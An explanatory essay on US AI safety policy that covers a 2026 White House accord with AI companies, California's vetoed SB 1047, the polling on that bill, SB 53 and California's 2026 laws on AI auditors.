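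"Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI of every kind, though the term usually means AI far more capable than any human. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the name more aspirational than accurate. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) has a date from long before the term became official because the agency updated an existing page on September 30, 2026. The page still lists testing, evaluation, guidelines and standards among NIST's activities.

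Meanwhile, Trump had turned to the states, which were passing their own AI laws. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs federal officials to challenge certain state AI laws in court and to consider withholding some federal money from states that keep them, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

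The administration later asked for some safety measures of its own in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on September 29, 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. (Later accounts list SpaceX in place of xAI, its AI business.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the companies' terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

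The accord originally had no dates. The White House announced some in early December, after its AI task force met the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every date without a completed audit.

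NIST's part of the 2023 order has survived best, since the agency still writes voluntary guidance and develops tests, and the former institute still evaluates models. The accord only partly replaces the order's reporting duty. Biden's order required companies to give the government the results of their safety tests. Under the accord, companies hire auditors voluntarily, and none of the published deadlines requires them to share the auditors' findings with the government. The accord also has no deadline for reporting large computing clusters or planned training runs. Those reports would have given officials notice of a powerful model before it existed.

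The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. This would require a new law or an existing one that gave it the power, as the Defense Production Act had given Biden.

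## California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make the developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. He said that it drew heavily on Biden's executive order. The order mainly required companies to tell the government about their models, but Wiener also wanted them to take precautions and face lawsuits if they did not.

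TechCrunch covered the bill closely, but no independent account credits Wiggers with any of that coverage. His colleagues wrote the four TechCrunch articles from August 2024 whose bylines are known. Maxwell Zeff wrote about the amendments that weakened the bill, Wiener's response to OpenAI's opposition, and former OpenAI employees' disappointment with the company. Devin Coldewey wrote about Elon Musk's support. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* credits TechCrunch with reporting that many of the amendments followed suggestions from the AI company Anthropic. It does not name a reporter, but Zeff's August 15 article covered this subject. Wiggers may still have written about the bill.

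### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) produced another covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Descriptions of the bill often mention only the $10 million condition. The fine-tuning threshold for operations is about four-fifths of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch, so ordinary fine-tuning would have fallen far short of it.

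Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable severity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

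Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. In the protocol, the developer had to explain how it would test the model and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a copy, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request.

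Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. It had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

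The main legal standard was "reasonable care", a familiar idea from negligence law. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court would consider how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols. The Attorney General could ask for damages or a court order. The largest fines would apply only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

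Three invented models show how the thresholds would have worked. Suppose computing costs 80 cents per 10^18 operations, and a company trains a model called Alder with 2 × 10^26 operations. Training would cost $160 million, so Alder would exceed both thresholds and its developer would have all the duties above. The maximum fine would be $16 million for a first violation that hurt somebody and $48 million for a later one.

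A year later the price has dropped to 50 cents. A second company trains Birch with 1.5 × 10^26 operations for $75 million. Birch is over the compute threshold but under the cost threshold, so its developer has none of these duties, even if Birch is as capable as Alder. As computing became cheaper, more such models would have fallen below the cost threshold, particularly because that $100 million threshold was to rise with inflation.

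A third company downloads Alder and fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $20 million. The result, Cedar, is a covered model, and the third company takes on a developer's duties. If it had used only 2.5 × 10^25 operations, for $12.5 million, Cedar would have been a "derivative" of Alder, and Alder's developer would have had to take reasonable care that Cedar did not pose an unreasonable risk. Alder's developer would not have needed the ability to shut Cedar down, because that duty covered only copies it controlled. On a literal reading, a fine-tuned copy that cost less than $10 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the safety protocol had to deal with every kind of modification.

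Holding developers responsible for other people's versions of their models revived the argument that Engler had started over the EU's AI Act. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI, and others feared that Meta would stop releasing its Llama models. Lawrence Lessig, a co-founder of Creative Commons, thought the bill would make open models more popular by making both harm and liability for it less likely. The limit on the shutdown duty addressed one of the open-source developers' objections, but a company would still have had to think harder before publishing a model than before offering it from its own servers.

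### Amendments, votes and veto

The bill was stricter at first. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a new Frontier Model Division that would issue safety standards and review developers' annual certifications. Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities, and certify its answer under penalty of perjury. The March version had no cost threshold, and it also covered any model that could be expected to perform about as well on common tests as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That last provision, which is not in the final text, would have included Birch and some much smaller models.

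On August 15 Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury from the bill. Instead, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within an existing state agency would approve changes to the thresholds. According to IAPP, the bill now required developers to take "reasonable care" that their models were safe, rather than provide "reasonable assurance". Critics still thought this too heavy a burden. Supporters replied that existing law already required reasonable care of AI developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. OpenAI and Meta remained critical, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in support.

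The Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to Bustamante (2024), *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. An override would have required two-thirds of both houses and been unusual, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Senate vote had met that threshold, but the Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed.

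Newsom's main objection was that size is a poor measure of risk. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so a law that covered only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for important decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. The EU's original draft, which regulated uses, was based on similar reasoning.

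In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener replied that Newsom had accused the bill of going both too far and not far enough. He called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in evidence, and said the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. None of this addresses the objection about size. Newsom's two complaints are also compatible, since a poor measure of risk can miss dangerous small models and burden harmless large ones.

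The complaint about burdens is the weaker of the two. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi argued that the safeguards mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. For a large model that posed little danger, the audits and paperwork would have been a nuisance, but a company that could spend over $100 million on computing could afford them. The ban on release depended on the risk of critical harm, not the model's size.

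Newsom's argument about small models was stronger, and Elizabeth Kelly of the US AI Safety Institute had made a similar point that summer. The bill partly addressed this by requiring the state to update the compute thresholds every year from 2027. But regulators could have adjusted the $100 million requirement only for inflation, so a dangerous model that cost less to train would have stayed outside the law however low they set the compute threshold. The performance test in the March version would have handled this problem better, although it would have been harder for developers to know in advance whether the law applied to them.

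A supporter could accept that size is a rough measure and still want the bill. The companies that train the most expensive models are likely to encounter new dangerous capabilities first, and they have the money to test for them. Rejecting the bill also did nothing to regulate the smaller models that worried Newsom.

### How the polls described the bill

Supporters and opponents of the bill could both cite polls. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, responded to the veto with a statement titled *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). The state's Chamber of Commerce, which thanked Newsom for the veto in a statement on its website, had a poll in which more people opposed the bill than supported it.

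| Who commissioned the poll | What the question said | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute (Californians, late August) | Developers of advanced AI would have to run safety tests, and would be liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions | 66–74% support |
| Center for AI Safety (Californians) | Companies would have to test the most powerful new systems and add reasonable safeguards if tests showed a risk of catastrophe, such as biological weapons | 77% support |
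| Economic Security Project (registered voters nationwide) | Nearly the same description, after a sentence on the bill's possible national impact | 78% support |
| California Chamber of Commerce | A new state agency would determine how companies could develop AI, small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and businesses might leave the state | 28% support, 46% oppose, 26% neutral |

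The AI Policy Institute favours regulation, and the organizations behind the next two polls were connected with the bill's sponsors. Their questions mentioned disasters and "reasonable" or "appropriate" precautions, but no costs, and it is hard to oppose reasonable safeguards against biological weapons. The Chamber's question left out the disasters and included an argument against the bill but none for it. The Chamber told respondents that startups could be fined for failing to "implement orders from state bureaucrats", although under the final text developers wrote their own safety protocols. The new agency in the question sounds more like the Frontier Model Division, which Wiener removed from the bill in August. Fines could reach tens of millions of dollars, as Alder shows, but a company that spends $160 million on computing is not a small startup.

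Support in the Center for AI Safety's poll was 49 points higher than in the Chamber's. The wording may not explain the whole gap, since the samples and answer choices may also have differed. Giving each description to a random half of the same sample would be a better test of the wording's effect. Still, most respondents probably knew little about the bill beyond what the pollster had just told them. The polls are good evidence that Californians like safety testing and dislike bureaucrats fining startups, but they are little help in judging what Californians would have thought of SB 1047 after hearing both sides.

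### SB 53 and the auditing laws

Wiener tried again with a bill tailored to win Newsom's support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). Newsom signed the bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Like SB 1047, it applies to developers of models whose training compute exceeds a threshold, the kind of threshold Newsom had criticised. It replaces SB 1047's threshold for training costs with one for revenue, and requires more disclosure from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

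Those large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also keeps whistleblower protections, incident reports and enforcement by the Attorney General. The reports now go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can also file them, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025).

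The largest change is in what developers must do about the risks. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, without prescribing particular standards. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care and barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The official descriptions of SB 53 include no equivalent of that ban or of SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the law each year, whereas SB 1047 would have let regulators change the compute thresholds themselves.

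Fines are lower but easier to incur. Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*, an online legal guide, puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, compared with $16 million for Alder's developer under SB 1047. But a large developer can be liable for breaking its own framework or making a prohibited deceptive statement, even if no one is harmed.

Lawmakers also considered a version that kept the audits but delayed them until 2030 so that the young auditing industry could grow, according to an earlier analysis for the California State Assembly. That requirement was dropped, and in September 2026 CIO Dive still described independent testing as voluntary.

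On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers may pay these organizations market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The law does not require anyone to undergo an audit, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not settle the case.

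The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and, from January 1, 2029, bars unregistered people from selling or conducting audits for compliance with state law. According to the official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, which would have better protected against auditors going easy on a future employer.

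Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards "more required or expected audits". OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called them a step in the right direction and said it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments. For now, the nearest federal equivalent is the voluntary White House accord. Its deadline for hiring auditors is a year before California's deadline for publishing its criteria for expert auditors.
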